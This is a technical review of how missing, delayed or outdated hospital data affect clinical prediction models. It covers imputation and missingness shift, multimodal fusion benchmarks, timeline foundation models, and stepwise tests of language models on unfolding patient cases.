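None of these methods necessarily protects against missingness shift. If every missing lactate is replaced with the same average value, a flexible model can learn that this exact value means "not tested" and predict 1% again. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that the prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of measurements even after a more elaborate imputation.

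A missingness indicator is an extra model input that is 1 when a value is missing. It can bias predictions even when live data are more complete than the training data. In the simulations of *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), adding an indicator made models underestimate the average risk when gaps in the training data had depended on the outcome and the data the models were later used on had no gaps.

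Developers should therefore compare methods on data with the gaps they expect in live use. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) chose among three algorithms on 64 public datasets, most of them unrelated to hospital records. Testing with the wrong pattern of gaps (scattered points instead of one long block, or the reverse) changed which algorithm they chose in 35.5% of comparisons. The average loss of accuracy was 1.14 percentage points, rising to 2.46 when 30% of values were missing.

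### Why advice for causal studies does not carry over

Medical statisticians often recommend multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results. They usually recommend it for studies that estimate an effect, such as how much a drug raises the risk of bleeding. In these studies, gaps can distort the estimate, and researchers may use the patient's outcome to help fill them. At prediction time, nobody knows the outcome yet, and the fact that a value is missing may help predict it.

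Catoire and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say what they take, so a blank makes the injury more likely. A developer can aim for either of two probabilities, where X_o stands for the observed values and M for the pattern of gaps:

- P(Y | X_o), which ignores the fact that some values are missing
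- P(Y | X_o, M), which uses it

Standard multiple imputation is used to estimate P(Y | X_o), the probability of an outcome given the observed values. It generally requires assumptions about why values are missing, and hospital data may violate them. Researchers can instead estimate P(Y | X_o, M), which also takes into account which values are missing (M). They can do this whatever the reason for the gaps, and the predictions are at least as accurate as long as values keep going missing in the same way. If that changes, which is called a missingness shift, the learned estimate of P(Y | X_o, M) may be wrong, whereas a correct estimate of P(Y | X_o) would still hold.

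In the lactate example, ignoring the blank means giving a patient without a result the overall risk of 4.8%. That is far too high on the completed records, where the true figure is 1%. On live data, this approach predicts 43 deteriorations among the 900 patients, while the original model predicts 9 and the actual number is 28. Ignoring the blank is therefore more accurate here, but it no longer uses the absence of a test to identify low-risk patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues found in experiments that when a shift changed the best possible prediction, ignoring missingness helped most if the missing values had been highly informative.

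There is little evidence from real patients. On the Bordeaux data, Catoire and colleagues report a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.165 for using a separate model for each pattern of missing values, and 0.228 for multiple imputation. But 21.7% of the patients had severe injuries, so predicting a 21.7% risk for everyone would have scored 0.170. The separate models did only slightly better than that, and multiple imputation did worse.

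Whichever probability developers choose, they can look for a shift by checking live calibration separately for patients with and without each important value, since an overall figure may hide the problem. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, a standard method produced sets of possible answers that included the true one for 90% of patients overall but only 82% of a group with few missing values.

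## What happens to a multimodal model when one source is late, outdated or absent?

A late radiology report can leave a multimodal model without an entire source, whereas a missing lactate result leaves only one of dozens of inputs blank. At 03:00, the invented patient's radiology report won't arrive for another two hours and forty minutes. How well the model performs without it depends partly on how the model combines its sources.

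### Three ways to combine sources

*MoE-Health* (2025), which presents a model for incomplete hospital data, describes three common designs for combining data sources. In early fusion, developers put the inputs from all sources into one long list and train a single model on it. In joint fusion, a separate neural network turns each source into a representation (a list of numbers that summarises it), and another network predicts from the joined representations. In late fusion, each source has its own complete model, and a final step combines their predictions.

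Researchers do not use terms such as "early fusion" consistently. *MedFuse* (2022), a model that combines X-rays with hospital records, has a separate network for each source, but *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes it as early fusion.

| Design | What it joins | What happens without the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Inputs | Something has to fill the X-ray's places in the list, often zeros or averages |
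| Joint fusion | Representations | Zeros fill the places, or the network skips them if its design allows |
| Late fusion | Predictions | The other models still work, but the final step needs a rule for the gap |

Missing input is easy to replace with zeros, but *GLR-MM* (2026) points out that zeros give no estimate of the missing information. A network that was never trained on them may also treat them as a very unusual X-ray. *MedFuse* passes the representations one at a time to a network that processes sequences, so it can run on a single representation when there is no image.

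Late fusion can still go wrong when the system combines the models' predictions, although it looks like the safest design. Suppose the laboratory model gives a risk of 10%, the X-ray model gives 40%, and the system averages them to 25%. Without the X-ray, the system should report 10%. If the software enters a zero for the missing prediction and still divides by two, it reports 5%, which is lower than either model's estimate. Even the correct 10% may fall below an alert threshold that the hospital chose using combined scores.

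### When one source does most of the work

Training adjusts a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong. If the radiologist's report says "pneumonia", the model can get most answers right from the report alone, which leaves few errors to teach it to read the image. When the report is late, the model has to rely on the image, which it has learned to read less well than the report.

Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *MuteBench* that many multimodal models rely on one dominant source in this way, and that missing data make the imbalance worse. Yin, Shou and colleagues (2025) write in *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* that a model can also become biased toward whichever source is present for the most patients.

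*CheXFuse* (2026) classifies chest X-rays as normal or abnormal using both the image and the radiologist's report, and it assumes that the report is available when the model runs. Because a radiologist has already judged the image by then, the paper presents its experiments as a test of fusing unequally informative sources, not as a simulation of screening unread X-rays.

Some models show how much weight they give each source. The model in *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) has a "gate", a value that is low when the prediction rests mainly on the health record and high when the X-ray has more influence. A gate can help developers notice a dominant source, but they still need to remove each source in turn and retest the model to measure how much its accuracy depends on that source.

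### Absent, delayed and stale sources

| Failure | Example | What the completed record shows | Does a "source missing" flag catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Nobody orders a CT scan | No scan | Yes |
| Delay | The X-ray is done but the report is unsigned | The report | Yes, but it looks like absence |
| Staleness | The feed supplies yesterday's X-ray with today's laboratory values | Both, with their dates | No |

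Delay is common, since radiology reports often take hours to arrive, but the completed record contains almost no trace of it.

Outdated data is harder to detect than missing data because the source is still present. Sometimes yesterday's image is the latest one, and the doctors are relying on it too. In other cases a newer image exists but has not reached the feed, so the model has older information than the doctors.

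*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) tests models separately with complete, missing and corrupted sources. A stale X-ray is most like a corrupted source, because it is present but misleading. A check of image quality would not catch the problem if the image is sharp, so the model needs to be given the image's age.

### Findings that were never true together

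Researchers who combine sources must decide which X-ray belongs with which laboratory values. They often pair the ones closest in time within a set window, which can create combinations that the patient never had at once.

Suppose the invented patient's first X-ray, at 02:30, shows clear lungs. Her oxygen level is normal at 10:00 but falls at 14:00, and a second X-ray at 15:00 shows fluid. Matching each oxygen reading to the nearest X-ray would pair the 10:00 reading with the second X-ray, taken five hours later, because the first was taken seven and a half hours earlier. The training data would then combine normal oxygen with fluid in her lungs. They would also contain temporal leakage, because the second X-ray did not exist at 10:00.

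Using only earlier X-rays fixes the 10:00 case. For a prediction at 14:30, this rule pairs low oxygen with clear lungs, which probably did not occur together either. But a live model would receive that pair, so the training data should include it. Inaccurate timestamps can still produce false pairs, for example when software records the start of the shift as the time of a nurse's observation.

### Who has every source?

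The respiratory failure study matched X-rays to record data within a set time window and excluded hospital encounters without a match. This simplifies training, but doctors order X-rays when they are concerned about a patient's lungs, so the patients used to train and test the model differ from those on the wards.

The group of patients with every source can also be small. In *MoE-Health*, 37.4% of admissions had every source, and two of the older models used for comparison were designed only for such patients.

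*Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) studied 20,000 adults in MIMIC-IV who left hospital alive after their first recorded admission. All had structured data, and some also had chest X-ray images, radiology reports or a discharge summary. The team predicted readmission within 30 days, and intensive care and death within 90 days. The AUROCs below come from 4,000 test patients.

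| Sources besides structured data | Patients | Readmitted | Intensive care | Test patients | AUROC, readmission | AUROC, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% | 928 | 0.723 | 0.769 |
| Reports | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% | 466 | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| Summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% | 499 | 0.665 | 0.788 |
| Summary and reports | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% | 1,836 | 0.809 | 0.885 |
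| Image | 5 | 100% | 0% | 1 | – | – |
| Image and reports | 69 | 11.6% | 1.4% | 16 | 0.250 | – |
| Image and summary | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| All three | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% | 254 | 0.822 | 0.895 |

A team that trained only on patients with data from every source would keep 6.5% of the cohort and 268 of its 2,749 readmissions. The readmission rate in the training data would be 20.7%, compared with 13.7% in the whole cohort. Unless the other inputs explained the difference, the model would overestimate the average patient's risk by about half.

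Liang and colleagues warn against concluding much from the small groups. All five patients with an image and no text were readmitted to hospital, but five patients are too few to show much about images. The AUROC of 0.250, far worse than chance, comes from 16 patients, of whom perhaps two were readmitted. Some of the larger groups also include few cases. If the 254 test patients with every source had the same rate of intensive care as their group overall, the AUROC of 0.895 is based on about 18 cases.

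Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of sources. Accuracy in predicting readmission was lower for patients with only a summary than for those with no extra source. The groups contain different patients, so this does not show that summaries make predictions worse. To measure what a summary adds, researchers would have to hide it from the model for patients who have one.

### Using the pattern of sources as information

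Liang and colleagues treat the pattern of available sources as a clue about the patient's health and the doctors' decisions. Their model uses it in three ways:

1. The fusion network receives a list of ones and zeros marking which sources are present. It uses this list to adjust the weight of each available source, and it ignores the missing ones.
2. During training, the team hides a source at random and makes the network reconstruct its representation from the others.
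3. After training, the team compares predictions with outcomes in separate validation patients. If the predictions for one pattern are too low or too high on average, a correction shifts them.

For pattern δ, the correction is the average error over the validation patients who have that pattern:

τ(δ) = average of (outcome − predicted risk)

In the paper's example, predictions for patients with only structured data have an average error of +0.08, so the model raises a predicted risk from 30% to 38%. A simple fusion model had an AUROC of 0.706 for readmission. Adding the first step raised it to 0.735, the second to 0.758, and the third, which includes recalibration, to 0.773. The best of 13 competing methods reached 0.741.

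These gains may not carry over to a live feed, partly because the patterns of missing data reflect how the dataset was assembled. It includes X-rays only from 2011 to 2016, and only for patients who had one in the emergency department, while the cohort covers 2008 to 2019. An image is therefore often missing because of how the dataset was built, not because of a doctor's decision. The same may be true of the discharge summaries missing for 35% of patients, since hospitals normally write one for every inpatient.

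The study also has a timing problem. It accepts summaries and radiology reports charted up to 24 hours after discharge, and Liang and colleagues say that the inputs are retrospective. A hospital could run the model a day after discharge and still have most of the 30 days left, but the prediction would come too late to influence the decision to send the patient home or to help anyone who returned on the first day.

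If the hospital instead ran the model at discharge, before doctors had filed any summaries, each pattern of available sources would cover a different group of patients, which is a case of missingness shift. The 9,209 patients with a summary and reports would join the 2,222 who have only reports. The readmission rate for "reports only" would rise from 8.7% to 13.3%, but the model would still use the correction the team had calculated for the original group. The 1,293 patients with every source would appear to have only images and reports, a group that originally had just 69 patients.

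Between 02:30 and 05:40, the invented patient has an X-ray but no report. Every patient waits for a report after a scan, yet only five of the 1,367 patients with an image have no report in the completed records. Adding more patients from the same source would provide few extra examples, so researchers who want to train or test a model for this waiting period have to recreate it.

### What MuteBench measured

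Zheng and colleagues compared six fusion models on nine datasets with more than 390,000 samples, including intensive care records, electrocardiograms, sleep recordings and wearable sensor data. They simulated two kinds of failure, each at 20% and 50%. In the first, they removed whole sources at random but always left at least one. In the second, they kept every source but cut blocks of time out of each signal. They ran each setting, including undamaged data, three times, for a total of 810 runs.

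A "source" here is usually a single sensor channel, such as one of the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram. Only the MIMIC-IV dataset, with 5,100 patient episodes, has separate streams for images, text, electrocardiograms and other clinical data.

The models belong to three families. Channel-independent models process each channel separately. A shared-specific model splits each source's representation into a part that it has in common with the others and a part of its own, so some of the common information survives a loss. Mixture-of-experts models contain several subnetworks and a router that decides which of them handle an input. Averaging the results over the nine datasets gives these falls in AUROC:

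| Family | 20% of sources removed | 50% of sources removed | 20% of each signal cut | 50% of each signal cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-independent (2 models) | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| Shared-specific (1 model) | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Mixture-of-experts (3 models) | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.036 |

The mixture-of-experts group lost the most performance in 16 of the 18 comparisons with whole sources removed. The grouping is debatable because one of the "channel-independent" models also uses a mixture of experts, but moving that model to the mixture-of-experts group would not change the order of the group averages. Removing whole sources reduced performance more than removing blocks of time on seven of the nine datasets.

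A hospital should compare models by the accuracy that remains when sources are missing, because a model that loses little may have been less accurate to begin with. On MIMIC-IV, the shared-specific model ShaSpec scored 0.656 with all sources and lost 0.041 when half were missing. FuseMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, lost 0.075 but scored 0.736 with half its sources missing, which was higher than ShaSpec's score with all of them.

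Model size did not predict tolerance. The correlation between parameter count and loss was −0.03, although with six models only a very strong relationship would have been visible. Design family explained only slightly more of the variation than size did. Training with gaps in the data seemed to help up to a point. Maestro was trained with up to 40% of its inputs removed, and on one set of wearable data its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.931 with 20% of channels missing and to 0.864 with 50% missing.

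Zheng and colleagues also tried filling the gaps in electrocardiograms with a generative model. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.038 when blocks of time were missing, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing. The drop is unsurprising because the generative model worked on each lead separately, so it had no data to reconstruct a missing lead from.

### Gaps that appear only after training

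In the main experiments, the training data had the same gaps as the test data. The results therefore apply to a hospital that trains on realistically incomplete records. They probably understate the harm to a model trained on completed records.

One smaller experiment comes closer to that situation. The team trained three models on one electrocardiogram dataset, fitted a final layer on complete recordings from another, called Chapman-Shaoxing, and removed half the leads only in the test. The main experiments used the second dataset too, which allows a rough comparison of the falls in AUROC:

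| Model | Half the leads missing in training and test | Half the leads missing in test only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIMB (channel-independent) | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| ShaSpec (shared-specific) | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Flex-MoE (mixture-of-experts) | 0.046 | 0.070 |

All three models lost more performance when they hadn't been trained with such gaps. But the models in the second column were also transferred from another dataset, which may explain some of the difference. When the team removed blocks of time instead, only ShaSpec lost clearly more performance without that training.

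Random removal also leaves out much of what happens in a real delay. *GLR-MM* uses it and acknowledges that it does not reproduce every clinical workflow, and Zheng and colleagues list failures that affect several sources at once as an open problem. Four differences matter most for late data:

- **Recent items go missing first.** The pending report describes the latest scan, which is often the most informative one.
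- **The patient's condition affects the gaps.** Sicker patients have more tests and scans, so they also have more results on the way.
- **Late data arrive eventually.** When a report reaches a model that runs every hour, the score can jump without any change in the patient.
- **An old version may fill the gap.** Random removal leaves a blank, while a live feed may supply yesterday's report.

### A delirium model that held up in live use

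At least one multimodal model seems to have performed well on live data. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarises a paper in *JAMA Network Open* on a model that predicts delirium, a state of sudden confusion, in patients aged 60 and over. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed the model, and a second hospital in the same system, Mount Sinai Morningside, ran it live without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.91 at Morningside and 0.94 at the original hospital.

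*Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-model system that does not depend on scans or radiologists. The first model produces a risk score from the notes that nurses and doctors wrote in the previous 12 hours. The second combines that score with laboratory results, vital signs, electrocardiogram measurements and nursing assessments. The most influential inputs are whether patients know who and where they are and what day it is, followed by the note score. Staff probably update the orientation assessments and notes often, and the system runs once a day, so a delay of a few hours may do little harm.

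However, the live AUROC at Mount Sinai is probably too high. It was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on stored test data. The supplement by Friedman and colleagues shows that only 3,031 of the 19,615 live admissions included a delirium assessment, and staff used the model's score to decide whom to assess first. The published sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value together imply about 540 cases in all 19,615 admissions, close to the 519 that the assessments found. The calculation therefore seems to have counted everyone without an assessment as free of delirium. If the model gave a patient with delirium a low score and nobody assessed them, that would count as a correct prediction. If Morningside chose patients for assessment in the same way, its figure of 0.91 has the same bias.

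Delirium was confirmed in 25.9% of flagged patients at Morningside and 19.4% at Mount Sinai (the model's positive predictive value). Yesil warns that so many false alarms could tire staff and undermine their trust. But an alarm only prompts a bedside assessment, and before the model, the Mount Sinai team tried to assess every eligible patient. The team found 184 cases in 3,992 assessed admissions over 13 months before the model and 519 in 3,031 over 13 months with it, although the later patients were also sicker.

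## Do foundation models and language models have the same problem?

Developers train a foundation model once, on a very large amount of data, and then use it for many tasks. Timeline models are foundation models that read a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, while language models such as GPT read it as text. Neither needs a value in every cell of a table, so the software does not have to fill in a number for a missing lactate. But in training or testing, both can receive information before it would have been available in live use, and in live use both have to work from a record whose latest hours are incomplete.

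### Models that predict the next event

A timeline model represents each event as one or more tokens, which are short codes for items such as the start of an emergency visit, a lactate test or a result in the top tenth. It learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a sequence x₁ to xₙ, it learns the factors of

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software feeds a patient's history into the model, which generates many possible continuations. If 12 of 80 simulated futures include a death within 30 days, the predicted risk is 15%. ETHOS, the model in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* (2024), works this way and needs no separate training for each outcome.

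A later system built on ETHOS updates a patient's risk estimates after every token. In an example from *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025), the token for a lactate test raised a combined risk score from 0.41 to 0.56, and the next token, which gave the result, brought the score back down. The two tokens are adjacent in the stored sequence, but in a hospital the result may come an hour after the blood draw. If a live feed delivered the first token at the time of the draw, the score would stay at 0.56 until the laboratory reported the result.

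*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) applies the method on a much larger scale. It describes Comet, a family of models from Epic and Microsoft trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients, drawn from records pooled by 310 health systems. Without task-specific training, the largest version matched or beat single-purpose models on most of 78 tasks, which included predicting diagnoses, complications and hospital use.

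### Why hiding later positions does not hide late results

During training, a mask stops the model from using tokens that come after the one it is predicting. This prevents leakage only if the sequence follows the order in which information arrived. If developers sort events by event time, a blood culture from 02:15 comes before a prediction at 03:00, even though the laboratory doesn't report the result until day two. The mask then enforces the event condition but not the availability condition.

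Comet's sequences place several kinds of data earlier than a live system could have read them:

| Item | Position in Comet's sequence | When a live system could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | When staff collected the sample | When the laboratory reports it |
| Diagnosis | Start of the visit or midnight of the date documented, whichever is later | When someone enters it, often hours later |
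| Billed procedure | When the procedure started | When someone enters the code, sometimes after discharge |
| Medication order | When the clinician placed the order | At about the same time |

Comet places each diagnosis at midnight, at the start of the day, because the data give only the date it was documented. If the invented patient's doctor records sepsis at noon, the diagnosis appears before 03:00 in her stored sequence, so a test that cut the sequence at 03:00 would include the diagnosis it was asking the model to predict. Waxler and colleagues warn that placing laboratory results at collection time requires care to ensure that a test uses only available information.

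The ordering probably has little effect on Comet's published results. Many of the tasks involve predicting outcomes one to three years after the end of a clinic visit or a change of medication, so a few hours make little difference. For predictions of everything that would happen during a visit, the team cut the sequence before that visit's diagnoses. The ordering would matter much more if a hospital used such a model to predict deterioration overnight.

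Ordering by event time can also teach a model the wrong reasons for treatment. Suppose a doctor gives the invented patient antibiotics at 02:40 because of her fever. In the stored sequence, the positive culture from 02:15 comes first, so the model learns that antibiotics tend to follow positive cultures. On a live feed there is no culture result at 02:40, so the model may underestimate how likely treatment is.

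The problem recurs throughout the stay when a model makes many predictions per patient. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that combines notes, chest X-rays and other hospital data to make a prediction after every event. Its MIMIC-IV timelines place notes at their charted time and X-rays at the time of the scan. If a doctor writes a note at 11:00 about a visit at 08:00, the model can therefore use it in predictions for the three hours before it was written.

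It is unclear how much such ordering raises accuracy in tests of timeline models. The experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which backdated diagnoses inflated the AUROC, used a logistic regression. A timeline model can exploit a leaked code in more ways, but it also has more other information to use.

### Separate events for order, collection and result

In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful design at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They trained timeline models on the records of about two million patients. Half the models received each laboratory test as a single event at the time of the final result. The others received the order, sample collection and result as separate events, each at its own time, along with the separate stages of other multi-step work.

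Both versions keep laboratory values out of the sequence until they are final. The version with separate events can also distinguish a pending test from one that nobody ordered, since a pending test appears as an order and a collection with no result. Using separate events raised the AUROC by an average of 0.007 across 74 prediction tasks and improved it on 64 of them, but needed about 36% more computation.

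The gain disappeared when Guo and colleagues applied the models to MIMIC-IV, which has no equivalent record of the stages. They also suspect that the timing of orders and results differs too much between hospitals for the pattern to transfer. The 0.007 gain was measured on stored records, with predictions made at midnight on the day of admission, so it may understate how much order events help predictions made a few hours after arrival, when more results are pending.

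### Why the end of a live timeline looks too quiet

A completed timeline cut off at 03:00 is usually as dense in its last hour as in the hours before. A live timeline is sparser at the end because the newest results and nursing entries have not arrived yet. Training sequences built from completed records sorted by event time lack this sparser ending. Training on 118 million patients instead of one million does not add it, because all their records have been filled in.

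Comet represents time with tokens for intervals, from "1–5 minutes" up to "3–6 months". Waxler and colleagues explain that these tokens let the model recognise patterns of missing data, for example when a patient has been getting care elsewhere. But the same token would represent both an hour in which nothing happened and an hour whose results have not arrived. If the invented patient's last entry before 03:00 is from 01:50, her timeline ends with 70 empty minutes. In the training data, such gaps during emergency visits probably occur mostly when staff were not worried about the patient.

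The model cannot fill this gap by simulation, because it generates events only from the present onwards. When the lactate result arrives at 03:05, a system that sorts by event time has to insert it at 02:10, before tokens the model has already processed, and run the sequence again. A system that sorts by arrival time can add the result at the end.

*EHR2Path* (2025), which presents another model of patient timelines, cautions that the model predicts what staff are likely to record next, not everything that is true of the patient. Such a model therefore also learns to predict delays in documentation.

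Delays of a few hours affect models less if they work with whole visits. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes RAVEN, which predicts all the events of a patient's next visit from earlier visits. Its developers used records from about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Staff have usually completed the record of one visit before the next begins, unless the patient returns within days. But because RAVEN works with whole visits, it cannot update its prediction during a stay.

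No test of a timeline model on a live feed seems to have been published, although hospitals may have run some privately. RAVEN's developers tested it on stored records from their own hospital and another health system. Waxler and colleagues leave prospective studies to future work, and *EHR2Path* calls for them before any broader clinical use. Comet's test patients came from the same years as its training patients, so its results do not show how well it performs on patients from later years.

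### From a case summary to a case that unfolds

Researchers have often tested language models in medicine by giving them a case summary, a few paragraphs covering the patient's history, examination and test results, and asking for the diagnosis. The writer of the summary has already decided which tests to order and which findings to mention, so the model only has to interpret the results.

A stepwise test first gives the model what staff knew when the patient arrived, then adds information as the case proceeds. Depending on the design, the model may have to ask the patient questions, choose tests, start treatment or decide to wait. These tests are closer to hospital work, and models usually score lower on them.

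In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested language models on real hospital admissions. The models struggled when they had to gather and combine the information themselves. These models were much weaker than today's, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Newer studies still find that models perform better at some stages of a case than at others. Chen and colleagues review this literature in their November 2026 study. In work they include from 2026 by Rao and colleagues, models were accurate on final diagnoses but failed in more than 80% of attempts to list the plausible diagnoses. In a 2025 study, models did better once examination results were available than when they had to choose the examinations or plan treatment.

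### EarlyDx: diagnosis at the moment of admission

EarlyDx, which Li and colleagues released in July 2026, tests language models at a fixed point, the decision to admit an emergency patient to hospital. The model receives the patient's record up to that point as text and writes its own list of diagnoses. The reference answers are the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit, not those for the whole hospital stay.

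Some billed diagnoses still depend on information that arrives after admission, such as a culture result. Li and colleagues therefore used another language model to compare each diagnosis with the record at admission. It classed 32.7% of the diagnoses as directly supported, 37.0% as partly supported and 30.4% as unsupported. The main score counts only the directly supported ones.

Precision is another name for positive predictive value and recall for sensitivity, counted here over diagnoses instead of patients. The F1 score is high only if both are high:

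F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model trained on EarlyDx | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| A clinician, on 1,000 of the cases | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

The clinician's low score shows that F1 is a poor measure of clinical skill here. The reference contains about 1.4 diagnoses per patient, and the clinician listed 2.6, including possibilities a doctor would want to rule out. GPT-5.5 and Claude lost precision in the same way. The small model had learned from the training data how few diagnoses the hospital usually bills.

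EarlyDx normally filters the record by event time. Switching to availability times removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and lowered the small model's F1 from 0.546 to 0.512. Precision fell from 0.519 to 0.487 and recall from 0.575 to 0.538.

Li and colleagues regard this effect as modest, and on average it is, but it comes entirely from the 11.7% of patients for whom the model's answer changed. If those patients had a typical number of diagnoses, their F1 must have fallen by about 0.3, which is a large loss. The team had apparently trained the model on records filtered by event time, so retraining it on only the data that was readable at prediction time might recover some of the loss.

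The test provides little evidence about late laboratory results, because only 16% of patients had any results in the record at that point. This is surprisingly few, given that patients had typically spent more than four hours in the emergency department. Li and colleagues also report the comparison only for their own model, so the drop in performance for GPT-5.5 or Claude is unknown. The baseline is slightly uncertain too, because the main results table gives an F1 of 0.51, which fits the stricter filter, while the paper describes the looser one as its standard setting.

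Li and colleagues conclude that language models mostly copy diagnoses that the record already names. About 43% of the supported diagnoses appear word for word in the input. Models without extra training found 37–65% of these, but only 3–31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. If this conclusion is right, such models would miss many more diagnoses when the reports that name them are late. However, these figures imply an overall recall of at most 46%, while GPT-5.5's recall in the main results is 77%. The two analyses must have counted matches differently, so the size of the gap between named and inferred diagnoses is doubtful.

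The small model found 54% of cases of six emergencies, including sepsis, stroke and heart attack, while the clinician found 78%. When Li and colleagues counted only cases with direct evidence at admission, the model found 85%, so many of the cases it missed were still awaiting confirmation. They point out that training on recorded diagnoses rewards a model for not naming a diagnosis until it is confirmed, whereas a doctor has to raise a dangerous possibility before then.

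### The same admissions with and without the future

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly on 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital. They divided each stay into checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day with new results. At every checkpoint, the AI system had to give a working diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

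In the stepwise condition, the system received at each checkpoint only the results released by then, along with its own earlier decisions. In the complete-record condition, it received all the results from the stay at every checkpoint, but the instructions stated the time at which it was supposed to be deciding. Neither condition included the doctors' assessments and plans.

A language model then judged whether each decision was acceptable and whether it could harm the patient, given what was known at the time. A separate check covered two errors in the use of evidence. With complete records, the error was hindsight reliance, which means explicitly basing a decision on a result that did not exist yet. In the stepwise condition, the error was stating an unreleased result as if it were known.

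The table pools five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-3-27B and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. "Earlier decisions" are those before the final checkpoint.

| Measure | Complete record | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with an acceptable final diagnosis | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| Stays with at least one unacceptable earlier decision | 88.7% | 55.3% |
| Stays with at least one potentially unsafe earlier decision | 89.4% | 80.4% |
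| Earlier decisions that already named the final diagnosis | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Earlier decisions that were defensible at the time | 41.9% | 69.7% |
| Earlier decisions that relied on future results | 51.2% | – |
| Correctly diagnosed stays in which the model stated an unreleased result | – | 4.3% |

The final diagnoses had to be similar, because both conditions supply the same results by the last checkpoint. A test that scores only the final diagnosis therefore cannot detect the difference between the conditions. A test that compares each earlier decision with the final diagnosis would score the complete record slightly higher, at 90.9% against 87.4%, although far fewer of the decisions made with the complete record were defensible at the time.

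The design of the comparison partly explains the increase in unacceptable decisions. The judge marks a decision down if the evidence available at the time does not support it, and a model given the complete record can easily rely on later results. Such unsupported claims account for about 70% of the additional faults the judge found. A system in a hospital could not make this mistake because those results would not exist yet. The finding is mainly a warning about tests, which can make a capable model look unsafe by giving it the whole record, or accurate by scoring only its last answer.

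Some models also made different decisions when they had future results. With the complete record, Gemma ordered 0.67 fewer urgent tests per patient at admission and recommended 0.53 more treatments. It could skip tests whose results it already had, so a hospital would learn little from these runs about how well Gemma chooses tests.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, benefited most from the stepwise condition. It made at least one unacceptable earlier decision in 65.6% of stays when given complete records, but in 7.3% when given evidence stepwise. It relied on future results in 33.8% of its earlier decisions, compared with 83.9% for MedGemma. HuatuoGPT had the lowest rate, 21.6%, but made unacceptable decisions in nearly every stay under both conditions, so a low rate does not by itself indicate good decisions.

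The hindsight figure does not depend much on the judge. Chen and colleagues gave every result a random four-character code and found that 52.8% of decisions cited the code of a later result. The ratings of harm are less reliable. Across the hospital cases and two other sets of stepwise cases, the judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while physicians rated 23.5% that way. The absolute rates of unsafe decisions in the table are therefore probably too high, though physicians did not rate the complete-record runs.

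The stepwise runs were far from safe, even by the physicians' standard. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of stays, but 35.2% of those stays included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the study used one of them as a second judge.

Physicians rated 23.0% of decisions at admission as potentially unsafe. This rose to 29.0% at the second-to-last checkpoint, when the systems had much more evidence, so limited data at the start of a stay does not seem to be the main cause. The most common fault was failing to recommend something urgent.

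### Does it help to say that a result is pending?

Language models appear to have an advantage over models with a fixed table of inputs. Hospital software can write "lactate: blood drawn 02:10, result pending" into the prompt, and the model can read it without a new input column or retraining. A good answer might then be to treat for sepsis now and check the lactate in half an hour.

Some evidence suggests that models handle missing results sensibly. In the stepwise runs, they rarely invented results that had not been released. This was about as rare for patients from MIMIC-IV, where it happened in 6.0% of correctly diagnosed stays. These rates are per stay, and each stay includes several decisions, so the rate per decision is lower.

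In the complete-record runs, the models used results from after the decision time in half of their decisions, even though the instructions specified that time. Developers therefore have to remove information that a model should not have from the input, because they cannot rely on an instruction to ignore it. A note that a result is pending is safer because it contains no value for the model to misuse.

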